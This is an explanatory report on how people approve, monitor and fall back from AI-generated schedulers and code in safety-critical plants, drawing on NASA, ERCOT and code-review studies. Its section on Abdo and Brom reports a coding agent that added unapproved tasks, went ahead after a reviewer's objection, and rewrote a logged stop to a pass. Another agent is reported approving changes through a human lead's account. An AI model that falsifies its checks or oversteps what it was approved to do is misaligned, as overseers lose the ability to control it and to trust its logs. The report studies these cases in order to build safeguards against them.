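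Most of this guidance concerns AI that operates as part of a system. It applies most directly to an agent that both writes a schedule and carries it out. NASA calls for approval gates and clear limits on authority for such agents. The handbook also advises projects to measure how often people override the AI and how long they spend on each task. Few overrides may mean that the schedules are good or that nobody is checking them, and projects can distinguish the two only by using test cases with known faults.

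The next international standard, ISO/IEC 22440, has the same gap. Ladkin reports that it will cover neural networks enclosed within critical systems, and that many of the people revising IEC 61508 are also working on it. Enclosed networks pose a different problem from code that a neural network wrote beforehand.

Companies may also want language models to write the safety documents. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI suggests that AI could generate the documentation that supports certification. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) looked for evidence that this is effective. They reviewed 14 works on using language models to write or criticise the argument in a safety case, and only eight described any test of effectiveness. Some tested the model on notation it could have learned from online manuals. Others asked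 it to reproduce small academic examples that were published before its training ended and so may have been in its training data.

In one of the better results, a model fully identified more than half of the known objections to an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. Graydon and Lehman concluded that none of the studies had shown the method to work for a full safety argument, and that such tools remain "experimental". Their review dates from May 2025, and newer models would probably score higher on the same tests, but their main objection would still apply. Writing a safety argument forces engineers to think about what could go wrong. Supervising a machine that writes it is a different task, and nobody has shown that people do it well. An engineer who writes out why one pump must keep running may remember that the third pump is out of use, but may not remember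 it when approving a fluent paragraph on the same subject.

Thomas and Wagner (2026) are more positive in *Culture Clashes*, a paper for the engineering society SAE. They find that language models can substantially benefit the engineering of safety-critical systems but pose significant risks without safeguards. They classify each use by how independently the model acts, how much its output affects, and how easily people can observe what it produced. They warn against both relying on the models too much and rejecting them without good reason.

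By those criteria, a language model that drafts a maintenance scheduler for an engineer to test has little independence, and people can inspect everything it produces. A model that rewrites the scheduler overnight and sends the new timetable straight to the crews has far more independence, and its code may be in use before anyone has seen it. European law may well treat both as optimisation, so the company itself has to impose the stricter controls on the second.

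## The steps of approval, from the request to the running schedule

A site can arrange the checks described so far into eight steps, from the request to the program's removal from service. The table shows these steps for a new maintenance scheduler at the pump plant, where at least one of two cooling pumps must always run.

| Step | What the person sees | Question to answer | Record that remains | What sends the work back |
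|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Approve the specification | A numbered list of rules, data sources and missing values | Are these all the rules, and do they fit the plant today? | The approved version, with name and date | A missing rule, an invented figure, or wording that nobody can test |
| 2. Generate | The finished code, or a question from the model | Can anyone supply what the model lacks? | Prompt, model version, files supplied, code produced | A missing value, or a change outside the task |
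| 3. Check automatically | Failed tests, and rules that have no test | Did each safety rule get a test in which it binds? | Results for this exact version of the code | Any failed or missing test |
| 4. Review | Specification, code and sample schedules | Does the code apply every rule, and what has everyone forgotten? | The reviewer's own tests and findings | A rule without code, or a rule nobody wrote down |
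| 5. Rehearse | A simulated run, or the new schedule beside the existing scheduler's | Why do the two schedules differ? | Each difference and its explanation | A difference that nobody can explain |
| 6. Release | The results so far, the limits on use and the fallback | May this version direct real work, and which work? | Name, time, version and limits | Code that differs from the tested version, or a fallback that nobody has tried |
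| 7. Monitor | Each schedule, the checker's rejections and changes made by hand | Is the schedule reasonable, and does the plant still match the specification? | Inputs, schedules, rejections and overrides | A near miss, a run of rejections, or a change such as a second crew |
| 8. Withdraw | The fault, and a list of schedules already issued | What has to stop, and what replaces it? | The reason, the cancelled schedules and the version restored | The program stays out of service until it passes the earlier steps again |

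Steps 1, 4 and 6 are the approval steps. The other steps produce the evidence for the approval decisions or show later that a decision was wrong.

A change sends the work back to the earliest step it affects. If a reviewer edits one line of code, the new version returns to step 3. If an operator mentions that the third pump is out of use, the specification returns to step 1, because the tests and the checker may contain the same mistake.

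When a site rehearses the new scheduler beside an existing one, it should explain any saving as well as any loss. If the old program plans 8 hours of work and the new one plans 6, the new one may be better or may lack the pump rule. The site should also add invented cases in which each safety rule restricts the schedule, because the real cases may not include any.

### Keeping the model to what people approved

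An approval covers only the version the approver saw. Software can calculate a hash of the code, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. At release, the installation software compares the code's hash with the one in the test and review records, and blocks the installation if they differ.

Telling the model what is out of scope also helps. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) cites a pilot experiment in which a coding agent attempted 76 tasks with and without a statement of what it was and wasn't authorised to do. The agent went beyond the request in 17.1% of runs without the statement and in none with it.

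Abdo and Brom's own study shows how far such instructions can be trusted over weeks of work. In their workflow, the programming agent Claude Code writes a decision record, a specification, a plan and a list of tasks, and the user must approve each document before the agent starts the next. A second agent reviews the documents against a fixed list of defects. A third carries out the tasks and may change only the files that each task names. After every block of tasks, the main agent compares the project folder with an earlier inventory and must stop if it finds a change that no task declared.

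The researchers studied the logs of nine pieces of work from seven projects they had run themselves. Four were software, including a numerical solver, and the other five were books, a research dossier and the paper itself. In the four projects with surviving reports, the reviewing agent found at least one defect serious enough to block progress in the first version of every specification. The most common defects were technical claims without evidence and acceptance criteria too subjective to test. Nobody confirmed how many of these findings were correct.

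The main agent recorded undeclared changes in 11 of 247 file checks but stopped work over only four of them. Six of the 11 came from a cloud program synchronising the folder, which is a nuisance but not a danger. Other undeclared changes appear in the log as clean.

In a more worrying case, the agent asked whether to keep the original figures in a book chapter or replace them. The researchers told it to redo "the changes related to the author, etc.", and the agent treated this as consent to replace the figures. It added four tasks to a list that the researchers had already approved. The reviewing agent reported that nobody had approved the new tasks, but the main agent edited them and started the work within two minutes.

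When the researchers had the figures restored, the file check flagged the changes and the agent logged a stop. Seconds later, it ran a script to change that entry to a pass. The stop remains in the log only because the script targeted the wrong row. Work continued in the same session, and the researchers sent no message before the next check four minutes later.

The study has no control group, so it cannot show whether the approval steps prevented any errors. Two people studied their own workflow, and Claude Code analyzed logs it had written itself, so the counts are weak evidence about other workflows. The rewritten stop is still enough to show that a model can override a gate it runs itself, because that takes only one documented case.

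A plant can guard against this by having ordinary software hold the work and keep the log, and by preventing the model from editing either. The approval screen should offer a definite choice, such as "approve version 7" or "refuse", and never interpret a free-text reply. Abdo and Brom cite another study in which agents worked in loops whose limits were set only in the prompt, and one ran 67 rounds despite a limit of 30.

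The approval process should also ensure that the person named in an approval actually gave it. At a financial technology start-up that Abdo and Brom mention, the only approval for 71 of 263 accepted changes was one that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account. The log would have shown a person's name in each case. An agent should have no access to the accounts that people use to approve its work.

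### Four levels of access to a plant controller

Kersting and Benndorf (2026), in *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion*, describe an assistant for programming industrial controllers that leaves each consequential action to the engineer. It has four levels of access:

1. **Advice:** The assistant answers questions in text and uses no tools.
2. **Code:** It writes code when the engineer asks for it and displays the code in the conversation.
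3. **Compilation:** The engineer starts the compiler, which translates the code for the controller and reports any errors.
4. **Deployment:** The engineer confirms the transfer to the controller, and the machinery can then run the new program.

The engineer first gives the assistant the plant's list of input and output signals, its device labels, its hardware layout and its existing programs. This was not enough even for a small demonstration plant that sorts chrome, red and black metal discs by how much light they reflect. The researchers also had to explain where the discs were stored, what each sensor reading meant and which way the conveyor ran.

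Testing so far consists of a demonstration on this one plant. In the sample session, the engineer asks for a sequence of discs, compiles the code, asks whether black discs can also receive an insert, compiles again and deploys. Kersting and Benndorf report no success rate and no comparison with other ways of working, but they plan a quantitative evaluation.

Successful compilation doesn't show that a program works correctly. That takes a test with the real hardware or a review by an expert. Neither is one of the four levels, which control what the assistant can do, so an engineer may reach the deployment button with no evidence beyond a message that the code compiled. In a plant where a mistake could hurt someone, the button should stay locked until the safety tests, the review and the rehearsal are complete.

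### Two drives on Mars

Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) went through most of the eight steps before the Perseverance rover's drives of 8 and 10 December 2025. Signals take about twenty minutes to reach Mars, so engineers on Earth can't steer the rover in real time or stop it before an accident. Mistakes can be permanent, as when an earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out.

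Human drivers normally study the terrain and mark a route with waypoints, fixed places where the rover takes up new instructions. The waypoints are usually no more than 100 metres apart. For the two drives, Anthropic's Claude did this work. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, the engineers first gave the model data and experience from years of driving. Claude studied images taken from orbit, joined ten-metre segments into a path, and criticised and revised its waypoints. It then wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a language specific to Mars rovers.

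The engineers ran the commands through a simulation that they use every day for Perseverance, and checked more than 500,000 variables. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), the purpose was to make sure the instructions were compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic describes a check of the rover's projected positions and of hazards along the way. These checks are different, because a command can be valid for the software and still lead the rover into sand.

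The most important change for oversight came from the human review. The drivers divided the route through a narrow corridor more finely than Claude had, because images from the rover's own cameras, which Claude had not seen, showed the sand ripples on both sides more clearly. Studying the commands for longer would not have revealed the problem. A plant can do the same by giving reviewers information the model lacked, such as that morning's inspection notes or a conversation with the night shift.

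People also planned part of the second route. NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI* shows that the drivers set the first stretch on 10 December from images of the surface ahead. A caption in JPL's announcement nevertheless describes a route made "without the input of human route planners", which is true of Claude's waypoints but not of the whole drive.

The rover covered 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second. Claude had proposed the waypoints and the engineers had corrected them. The rover's self-driving software, AutoNav, chose the detailed path between waypoints and steered around obstacles, so the rover did not follow Claude's line exactly. AutoNav could choose routes only inside "keep-in zones" that the engineers had drawn on the map. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* displays the paths that AutoNav evaluated from moment to moment, and the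 drivers use such displays afterwards to work out why it chose one path over another.

Anthropic says the engineers estimate that using Claude this way will halve the time needed to plan a route. The company sells the model and publishes no measurements to support the figure, and JPL's announcement does not include it. It is also unclear whether the estimate counts the time spent preparing the data and reviewing the result.

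Two successful drives say almost nothing about how often such a drive would fail. By the formula given earlier for a record without errors, the highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence is

*U* = 1 − 0.05^(1/2) = 78%.

The drives also can't show how good Claude's routes were on their own, because engineers corrected the routes before the rover drove them, and AutoNav avoided obstacles along the way. To measure that, JPL would need reviewers to compare many routes planned by Claude and by human drivers over the same ground, without knowing who had planned each one. JPL could do most of this in simulation, without risk to the rover.

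### Releasing a scheduler in stages

Perseverance also carries a scheduler with a much longer record, the On Board Planner, which decides when the rover carries out the activities that people have requested. JPL began developing it in 2016, long before language models could write such software, so it is evidence about careful release, not about generated code. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) explains that until October 2023 the ground team fixed the time of every activity in advance. The planner now adjusts those times to conditions on Mars and to how long each activity actually takes.

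*Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025) describes how testers got realistic cases by converting plans from about 500 Martian days of earlier operations into plans for the new scheduler. They did not rely on these plans alone, because small differences in temperature, battery charge or duration can change the schedule. Most of their tests targeted single abilities, such as managing power or responding to a fault. They used four test systems, from a light simulation on an ordinary computer to a full working copy of the rover's hardware.

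Waldram (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*, calls the release that followed "crawl, walk, run":

1. **Rehearsal on Earth:** For two weeks in August 2023, the operations staff planned a day's work, ran it on the copy of the rover, and used the results to plan the next day.
2. **Trials on Mars:** The scheduler controlled the rover for about 30 minutes with dummy activities that moved nothing. The team also practised switching it off. A second trial added sleep, heating and radio contacts, and a third covered a full day of real work.
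3. **Limited use:** From October 2023 the scheduler could start activities earlier or later but had to keep them in the order that people had chosen.
4. **Wider use:** Later it could also change the order within limits, extend drives, and add optional activities when there was time and power to spare.

By January 2025 it had run 257 plans over 429 Martian days. The team had logged 25 anomalies related to the new method, out of 159 for the whole mission, and found far more of them on the ground than on the rover. None made the team return to the old method. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) reports more than 400 plans over more than 700 days by December 2025. That total contrasts with two AI-planned drives.

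Keeping the option to return to the old method takes a lot of work. Waldram explains that staff would have had to stay trained in both methods and keep all their tools compatible with both, and that the risk of sending a wrong command would have been greater. The team therefore worked to make the new scheduler cover every kind of task. But staff had practised switching in both directions before the release, and the mission temporarily returned to the old method for a software update and for a period when the Sun blocked communication. A site that keeps its old scheduler as a fallback should also use it from time to time so that staff remember how.

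The pump plant could first let the generated scheduler plan only valve inspections, then add work on pump A, and finally add work on both pumps. This limits the damage from most faults, but the missing pump rule would stay hidden until the last stage, because no earlier schedule could stop both pumps. Each expansion needs tests of the rules that begin to matter at that stage.

JPL's record comes from one scheduler that the team improved over several years. If a language model writes a new version of the plant's scheduler every week, no version stays in service long enough to build a similar record, so the site has to rely more on its tests and its checker.

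### Limits, fallback and override while the program runs

After release, people see the schedules and seldom look at the code again. At ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas electricity grid, a program calculates how much each power station should produce. ERCOT's operating procedure (2025) requires operators to make sure that the program has found a solution "and that the solution is reasonable". Colour-coded messages show the program's state, but operators need more judgement to decide whether a solution is reasonable. This is easier if the same screen shows the previous solution and the reasons for any large change.

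An engineer who later investigates a fault may be unable to reproduce it without the inputs and the exact version of the code that produced the schedule. The scheduler on the Perseverance rover revises its plan about 16 times on a typical day, and once did so 55 times. Reich and Chien describe how the rover sends back a summary of the whole schedule with the conditions before and after. Engineers can then run the same scheduling code on the ground from the same starting conditions and follow each decision. A plant can do the same if it saves the inputs and the code version with every schedule.

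Limits work best when separate software enforces them. Examples include the keep-in zones and the 40% minimum charge that planners must maintain in Perseverance's battery. The scheduler can allow a longer drive when the rover has more power than expected, but the command sequence can cut the drive short if the charge falls too low. In the pump plant, the independent checker blocks unsafe schedules before work begins. An electrical interlock could also prevent anyone from switching off the second pump while the first is off, even if a crew misread a correct schedule.

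The site also needs a fallback for when the scheduler fails or the checker rejects its output. In Texas, under a procedure in force since September 2026, a separate program checks for new dispatch solutions. If none has arrived for 425 seconds, emergency targets for the power stations take effect automatically (ERCOT, 2026). While these targets are in effect, the system blocks new solutions from the dispatch program to keep a partly recovered program from interfering with the fallback.

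ERCOT's *Emergency Basepoints Calculation and Deployment* (2006), written while the present system was being planned, describes an early version of the idea, in which the power stations would keep following their last targets and the operator would then enter changes by hand. This is sensible for a short failure, because demand rarely changes much in a few minutes.

The last schedule can be an unsafe fallback. Suppose pump A breaks down at 03:00 and the existing schedule has a crew taking pump B apart at 04:00. If the scheduler then fails and the plant keeps following that schedule, it will lose all cooling at 04:00. A safer fallback for this plant is to cancel all work on the pumps until a person has approved a new schedule. The checker should also test the fallback against the plant's present state, not only when it is written.

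A timer like the one in Texas responds when a program stops, but not when it makes a silent error, because a wrong schedule still arrives on time. To catch silent errors, the site depends on the checker and on someone who finds the schedule unreasonable and can act on that.

Operators can override the schedule in practice only if they have time to act and a fallback to replace it. The screen should therefore let them switch to the fallback with one action, and the site should not require a written justification until the plant is safe. An operator's own changes can be dangerous too, so they should go through the checker. If the checker rejects a change that the operator believes necessary, perhaps because the plant is in a state that nobody foresaw, the operator needs an emergency procedure that does not depend on the scheduler. SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in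 OT systems* notes that the cybersecurity agencies' guidance ends with a similar combination of human decisions, failsafe mechanisms and anomaly detection.

After a site withdraws a program and restores an earlier version, the withdrawn program's schedules may still be on crews' phones or on a noticeboard, and they are just as dangerous as before. The site can use its record of issued schedules to find out whom to contact. Somebody must also search past schedules for the same fault, because work done under them may have left equipment in an unsafe condition that nobody has noticed.

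### When there is no time for a full review

In *MAFIG*, the port system described earlier, one language model picks the functions that an emergency affects and another rewrites them, all in less than a second. The scheduling program consists of 8 such functions for the port, 15 for a warehouse and 25 for the deck of an aircraft carrier. The system tests each new function before adding it to its library, but Zhao and colleagues describe no human review at any stage.

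Tests of the system simulated emergencies, such as vehicle failures and an explosion on the deck. The same small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, handled these emergencies in three setups: given the whole scheduling problem, given only the affected functions, and given only the affected functions after extra training on examples from a larger model.

| Setting | Emergencies | Whole problem | Affected functions only | Affected functions and extra training |
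|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port | 199 | 25.6% | 62.8% | 98.5% |
| Warehouse | 398 | 25.9% | 55.5% | 95.0% |
| Carrier deck | 642 | 17.5% | 48.9% | 97.5% |

Before any extra training, limiting the task more than doubled the success rate in every setting. This is good evidence that a model makes fewer mistakes when it has less to change. The trained small model also took only 0.19 to 0.33 seconds on average, while GLM-4.7, the best of the much larger models tested, took 27 to 41 seconds and succeeded in 83–90% of cases.

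The trained system still failed in 39 of the 1,239 emergencies, or about one in 32. Zhao and colleagues do not say which safety rules a schedule had to obey to count as a success, so some failures may have been harmless, and some schedules counted as successes may have been unsafe. All the results come from simulations.

The design's weak point for safety is that a language model chooses which functions to change. If it selects the function that keeps cranes apart, the second model may rewrite that function. People should list beforehand the functions that an emergency change may alter, leave every safety rule off the list, and enforce the list with file permissions. The case of the rewritten stop is a reason not to rely on an instruction in the prompt.

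In the pump emergency, the site might let the model change which crew does which job and when each job starts, but not the pump rule, the checker or the record of which pumps are working. These limits reduce the number of ways a change can go wrong, but an edit to a permitted function can still break a rule that isn't written in the code. The checker has to catch the remaining errors. For a schedule this small, it would finish in a fraction of a second, so there is time to run it even in an emergency.

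A person may have more time to review a schedule than the system's speed suggests. The model can write the new schedule within a second of the breakdown at 03:00, but nobody touches pump B until 04:00. An hour is ample time for an operator to check a schedule of three jobs, but probably not enough to review the new code. The software can send out the harmless parts of a schedule at once and hold the rest for a person. On a carrier deck after an explosion, there may be no time for review. The only human decisions that can affect the outcome are then the earlier ones to approve the permitted changes, the checker and the fallback.

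A plant could make each emergency function expire when the emergency ends instead of keeping it in a library. The plant can save the code and the conditions in which it ran, and treat any proposal to reuse the code as a new request at step 1.

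## Who signs off, and how the workload is kept manageable

An approval step works only if the named approver knows enough to refuse and has time to review the code. At the pump plant, approving a new maintenance scheduler requires five kinds of knowledge or authority, and one person rarely has all five.

| Role | What this person brings | What this person signs for |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | The need for a schedule, and the list of jobs due | The request describes the work correctly |
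| Operations expert | Knowledge of the site, such as the third pump being out of use | The specification contains the site's rules |
| Modeller or programmer | The ability to read the formulas and the code | The code applies every rule in the specification |
| Safety engineer | Knowledge of what could cause harm and what protects against it | The safety rules, their tests and the independent checker are adequate |
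| Risk owner | The authority to delay work or spend money | The remaining risk is acceptable |

Each person should sign only for what they checked. If five people sign a form that says only "reviewed", each may assume that someone else looked for the pump rule.

A small site can combine some roles. The requester may also be the programmer who prompts the language model, if somebody else reviews the code. An operations expert trained in hazard analysis can do the safety engineer's work. The risk owner should be neither the requester nor the only reviewer, because they would then be judging their own request or evidence. So a schedule that could hurt someone needs at least three people, and usually more, because one reviewer rarely knows the plant, the code and the hazards. Safety standards may also require more separation. A schedule for painting offices needs only the requester and one colleague.

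### Why the requester needs a second person

A requester who forgot a rule when writing the request will probably forget it again when reviewing the code. Ambiguous wording also looks clear to the person who wrote it, and the requester usually wants the schedule soon.

The person who requests code from an AI agent is often its only reviewer. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined changes to public software projects. For 40.1% of the changes written by AI agents, the developer who started the agent was the only person who reviewed the change. The equivalent figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. Agent-written changes appeared to get more independent review than human-written ones if that developer was counted as an independent reviewer, and less if not. A site that counts requesters as reviewers can therefore report good review coverage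 even when nobody else has checked the code.

The requester may not understand the code either. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 others. In the survey, 49% said it was more common than before AI tools for authors to be unable to explain or justify a change, and 26% said it was less common. One interviewee used to review trusted colleagues' work more lightly, but now reviews every change as closely as an intern's.

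### The Amazon dispute

In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week. Fortune (2026) reported that one shut customers out of checkout and their accounts for six hours. How Amazon responded is disputed.

According to the Financial Times report *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, Amazon senior vice president Dave Treadwell wrote in a briefing note that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes. The newspaper also quoted a briefing that linked a "trend of incidents" to "Gen-AI assisted changes", among other causes. The reference to AI was deleted before the staff meeting about the outages.

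Amazon denies that it introduced such a rule. It said publicly that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blames its own systems for letting the engineer's mistake spread too far. Rogelberg (2026), in *'Proceed with caution'*, gives both accounts. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because neither the full briefing note nor the incident records are public.

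Amazon reportedly slowed down some changes. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* cites internal documents on a 90-day programme of extra precautions for about 335 critical retail systems. The programme reportedly covers systems based on their importance, regardless of who or what wrote the change.

In Amazon's version of events, an engineer acted on an AI tool's advice, so an approval rule limited to AI-written code would not have applied. The same could happen at a plant if a planner asks a chatbot which pumps are available, gets an answer based on an old drawing, and types it into the scheduler's data. Sign-off should therefore cover changes to data and settings as well as code. Limits on what one person can change also help. The Stack reported that Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems after a separate incident in its cloud business,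 which the company attributed to an engineer's overly broad permissions.

Other lessons from the shopping site do not transfer. More than 22,000 customers reported one of its failures, whereas a missing pump rule may draw no complaints until the cooling stops. Seniority is also a poor guide to who should approve a schedule, because a senior programmer may know less about the pumps than a junior operator. Sending every change to a few senior people can also overload them.

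### Forty changes and fifteen hours

Suppose a site's engineers submit 40 changes a day and a proper review takes 30 minutes. Three reviewers can each spend 5 hours a day on reviews.

Needed: 40 × 0.5 = 20 reviewer-hours.

Available: 3 × 5 = 15 reviewer-hours, enough for 30 changes.

Reviewers have time for 30 of the 40 daily changes at 30 minutes each, so ten are left over every day. If those wait, the backlog reaches 50 after a five-day week. If the reviewers try to get through all 40, the average review shrinks to 22.5 minutes, but the approval log will look the same as if every review had been thorough.

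Five hours of review a day is optimistic, since the median developer in the survey by Newman and colleagues spent only 6–10 hours a week on reviews. At 10 hours a week, or 2 a day, three reviewers could handle only 12 of the 40 changes, and the site would need ten to handle them all.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a company with a shortage of reviewers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of changes accepted. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the volume of changes grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

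| Share of changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automatic AI review | 19% | 84% |

Because the volume also tripled, these shares imply that roughly nine times as many changes received no human review. The company measured success by accepted changes, which did not reflect this increase.

The share of changes that reversed earlier ones did not rise, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. This inference is reasonable for faults that people notice, but developers don't reverse a change whose fault nobody has found, so the share is a poor measure of silent errors.

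AI reviewers alone may not be enough to help developers keep up with reviews. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 68% of those asked said that AI had made their reviewing faster, and 78% said that it had made it better. Yet developers who used AI for reviews reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who did not, perhaps because overloaded people are more likely to use it.

### Who bears the cost

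Generating code saves the requester time, but someone else does most of the work of checking that it is safe. For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 people with code-review experience and found that 77.8% had more changes to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. One respondent called it unfair if AI "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour".

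Other studies have found similar results. In *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), 84.3% of frequent AI users said AI had not reduced the time they spent on code reviews. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) compared open-source contributors before and after the launch of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Relative to other contributors, core developers wrote less code and reviewed more changes after the launch.

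These studies all cover ordinary software, and the surveys record what people believe about their own work. The imbalance could be worse at a plant, where the few people who know the safety rules also have other duties. A manager comparing the cost of generated and hand-written schedulers should include the reviewers' hours, and could charge those hours to the requester's budget. The requester would then have a reason to submit fewer and better-prepared changes.

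### What each remedy does to the sum

The table applies four remedies to the same 40 changes. The assumed effects are illustrative.

| Remedy | Assumed effect | Reviewer-hours needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 reviews of 30 minutes | 20 |
| Smaller changes | Leaving out unrelated edits cuts each review to 22 minutes | 14.7 |
| Automatic rejection before review | 10 of the 40 were second attempts after a reviewer found a fault; automatic checks now catch these faults first | 15 |
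| Limit on volume | Engineers submit at most 30 changes a day | 15 |
| Review by risk | 20 full reviews, and 20 short ones of 10 minutes | 13.3 |

Smaller changes save review time only if they leave something out. Splitting one 30-minute review into two 15-minute reviews saves no time, although each part may be easier to understand. Of the developers Newman and colleagues asked, 60% saw oversized changes more often than before AI tools, and 13% saw them less often. But splitting a change can hide a danger. Suppose one change lets crews service pumps A and B together whenever a third pump is available, and another lists the third pump as available. Each may look harmless to a reviewer who has not seen the other, so somebody still has to test them together.

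Automatic rejection has the most support from reviewers. In the same survey, developers asked to pick the two most helpful measures from a list most often chose a check by the author, by hand or with a tool, before anyone else reviews the change. Among the reviewers surveyed by Rahman and colleagues, 66.5% wanted AI-written changes to pass their tests before they would start a review. Both results are opinions, and neither study measured how many faults the practice prevents. A plant could automatically reject any change that lacks a test for each safety rule it affects. A person should still review changes that pass, since the tests may omit the same rule as the code.

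A limit on the volume of AI-written changes is the simplest remedy to enforce. Some respondents in a study by Rahman and colleagues proposed capping how many such changes one person may have open, but the study did not test this. Engineers could get round that cap by making each change bigger, so a cap on reviewer-hours is better. The site also needs to keep some reviewer time free for urgent safety fixes.

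Review by risk saves the most work in this example, but it depends on putting each change in the right group. The requester should not choose the group alone. Changes described as tidying the code without altering what it does deserve suspicion. In a survey by Rahman and colleagues, 52.3% of respondents would probably accept such a change without further explanation if it had passed its tests and a human had written it, but only 19.7% would if an AI had written it. The wording and order of the questions may have exaggerated the difference. The caution still makes sense for a scheduler, because tidying the code can undo a safety rule that is not written in any single line.

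If one of the three reviewers is ill, only 10 hours of review time remain, and none of these remedies is enough on its own. Combining automatic rejection with review by risk would leave 15 full reviews and 15 short ones, which take exactly 10 hours. A site with serious hazards should start with that combination, have the safety engineer decide which changes qualify for a short review, and hold back any changes the reviewers still don't have time for.

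### How oversight weakens

Reviewers may also become less careful as they get used to AI-written code. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten changes from AI agents over about seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in earlier reviews to 36.8% in later ones. The average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. The changes had not become smaller, and approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell.

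The agents may have improved, in which case more approvals and fewer comments would be justified. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality that could rule this out. Agarwal and colleagues found a trend that seems to contradict theirs. The share of accepted agent-written changes that no person had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the level for human-written changes, about 14%, by early 2026. The trends may both be real, because people could be reviewing a larger share of the changes but looking at each one less closely.

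A planner who only approves schedules may gradually forget which jobs conflict and why. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) builds on a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out that automation takes away the practice operators need for the rare cases when they must step in. Much of the recent evidence the 2026 paper cites comes from other tasks, such as essay writing, or from developers' own accounts. This evidence makes loss of skill plausible for planners but does not show how fast it would happen.

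New staff may never acquire the skill. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 62% of respondents agreed that their reviews felt less like mentoring than before AI tools, and 19% disagreed. Agarwal and colleagues describe a possible vicious circle in which shallow reviews teach people less, which makes their later reviews worse. They derived it from blog posts and forum discussions, and nobody has yet tested it as a whole.

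Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI, take breaks, and rotate between kinds of work, but they report no trials of these measures. At the pump plant, a planner could build one day's schedule by hand each month before opening the generated one. This would give the planner practice, and any difference between the two schedules might reveal a fault in the program. Rotation needs more care, because moving the one person who knows the pumps to other work could make the reviews worse.

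### Testing the reviewers

A site can measure how well its reviewers work by planting faults. The safety engineer removes the pump rule from a copy of a program, submits the copy for review, and tells the reviewer the result afterwards. The release software must block that copy whatever the reviewer decides. Mitchell and colleagues propose such tests and suggest that a reviewer who misses a fault could be given a break, a different task or retraining, but they give no results from testing code reviewers this way. Dissanayake and colleagues provide indirect support, as their participants improved after being told which defects they had missed.

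A small test measures a team's detection rate only roughly. If a team finds 12 of 20 planted faults, it scores 60%, but its true detection rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81% (the 95% confidence interval). If it finds 60 of 100, the range narrows to 50–70%. At one planted fault per working day, reaching 100 would take 20 weeks and use half an hour of the team's 15 hours each day.

The table compares planted faults with other ways of testing reviewers.

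| Method | What it can reveal | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults | The share of known faults that reviewers find | Proposed, with no trial results for code review | Reviewers may learn to recognise the planted kind |
| Second review of a sample of past approvals | Real faults that the first reviewer missed | Proposed, with no trial results | The second reviewer may miss the same faults |
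| Extra checks after a long run of approvals | A reviewer who approves everything | Suggested by the rise in approvals that Yu and colleagues found, but untested | Good code also produces long runs |
| Tracking review times and rejections | Shorter reviews or fewer objections over time | Indirect; in one experiment, successful reviews took longer | People can leave a review open without reading it |
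| Tracking requests for more information | Fewer questions when the stakes are high | A new proposal, untested | A well-prepared change may need no questions |

A long run of approvals is easy to misread as carelessness. If 98% of programs are sound, even a perfect reviewer has a 36% chance (0.98^50) of approving 50 in a row. Such a run is a reason to recheck a few of the programs, but not to accuse the reviewer.

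Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may try to raise their scores instead of reviewing well. A site can reduce this risk by keeping the scores out of pay and promotion decisions. If several reviewers miss the same planted fault, the site should add a test or a checker rule for it, since telling people to be more careful is unlikely to help.
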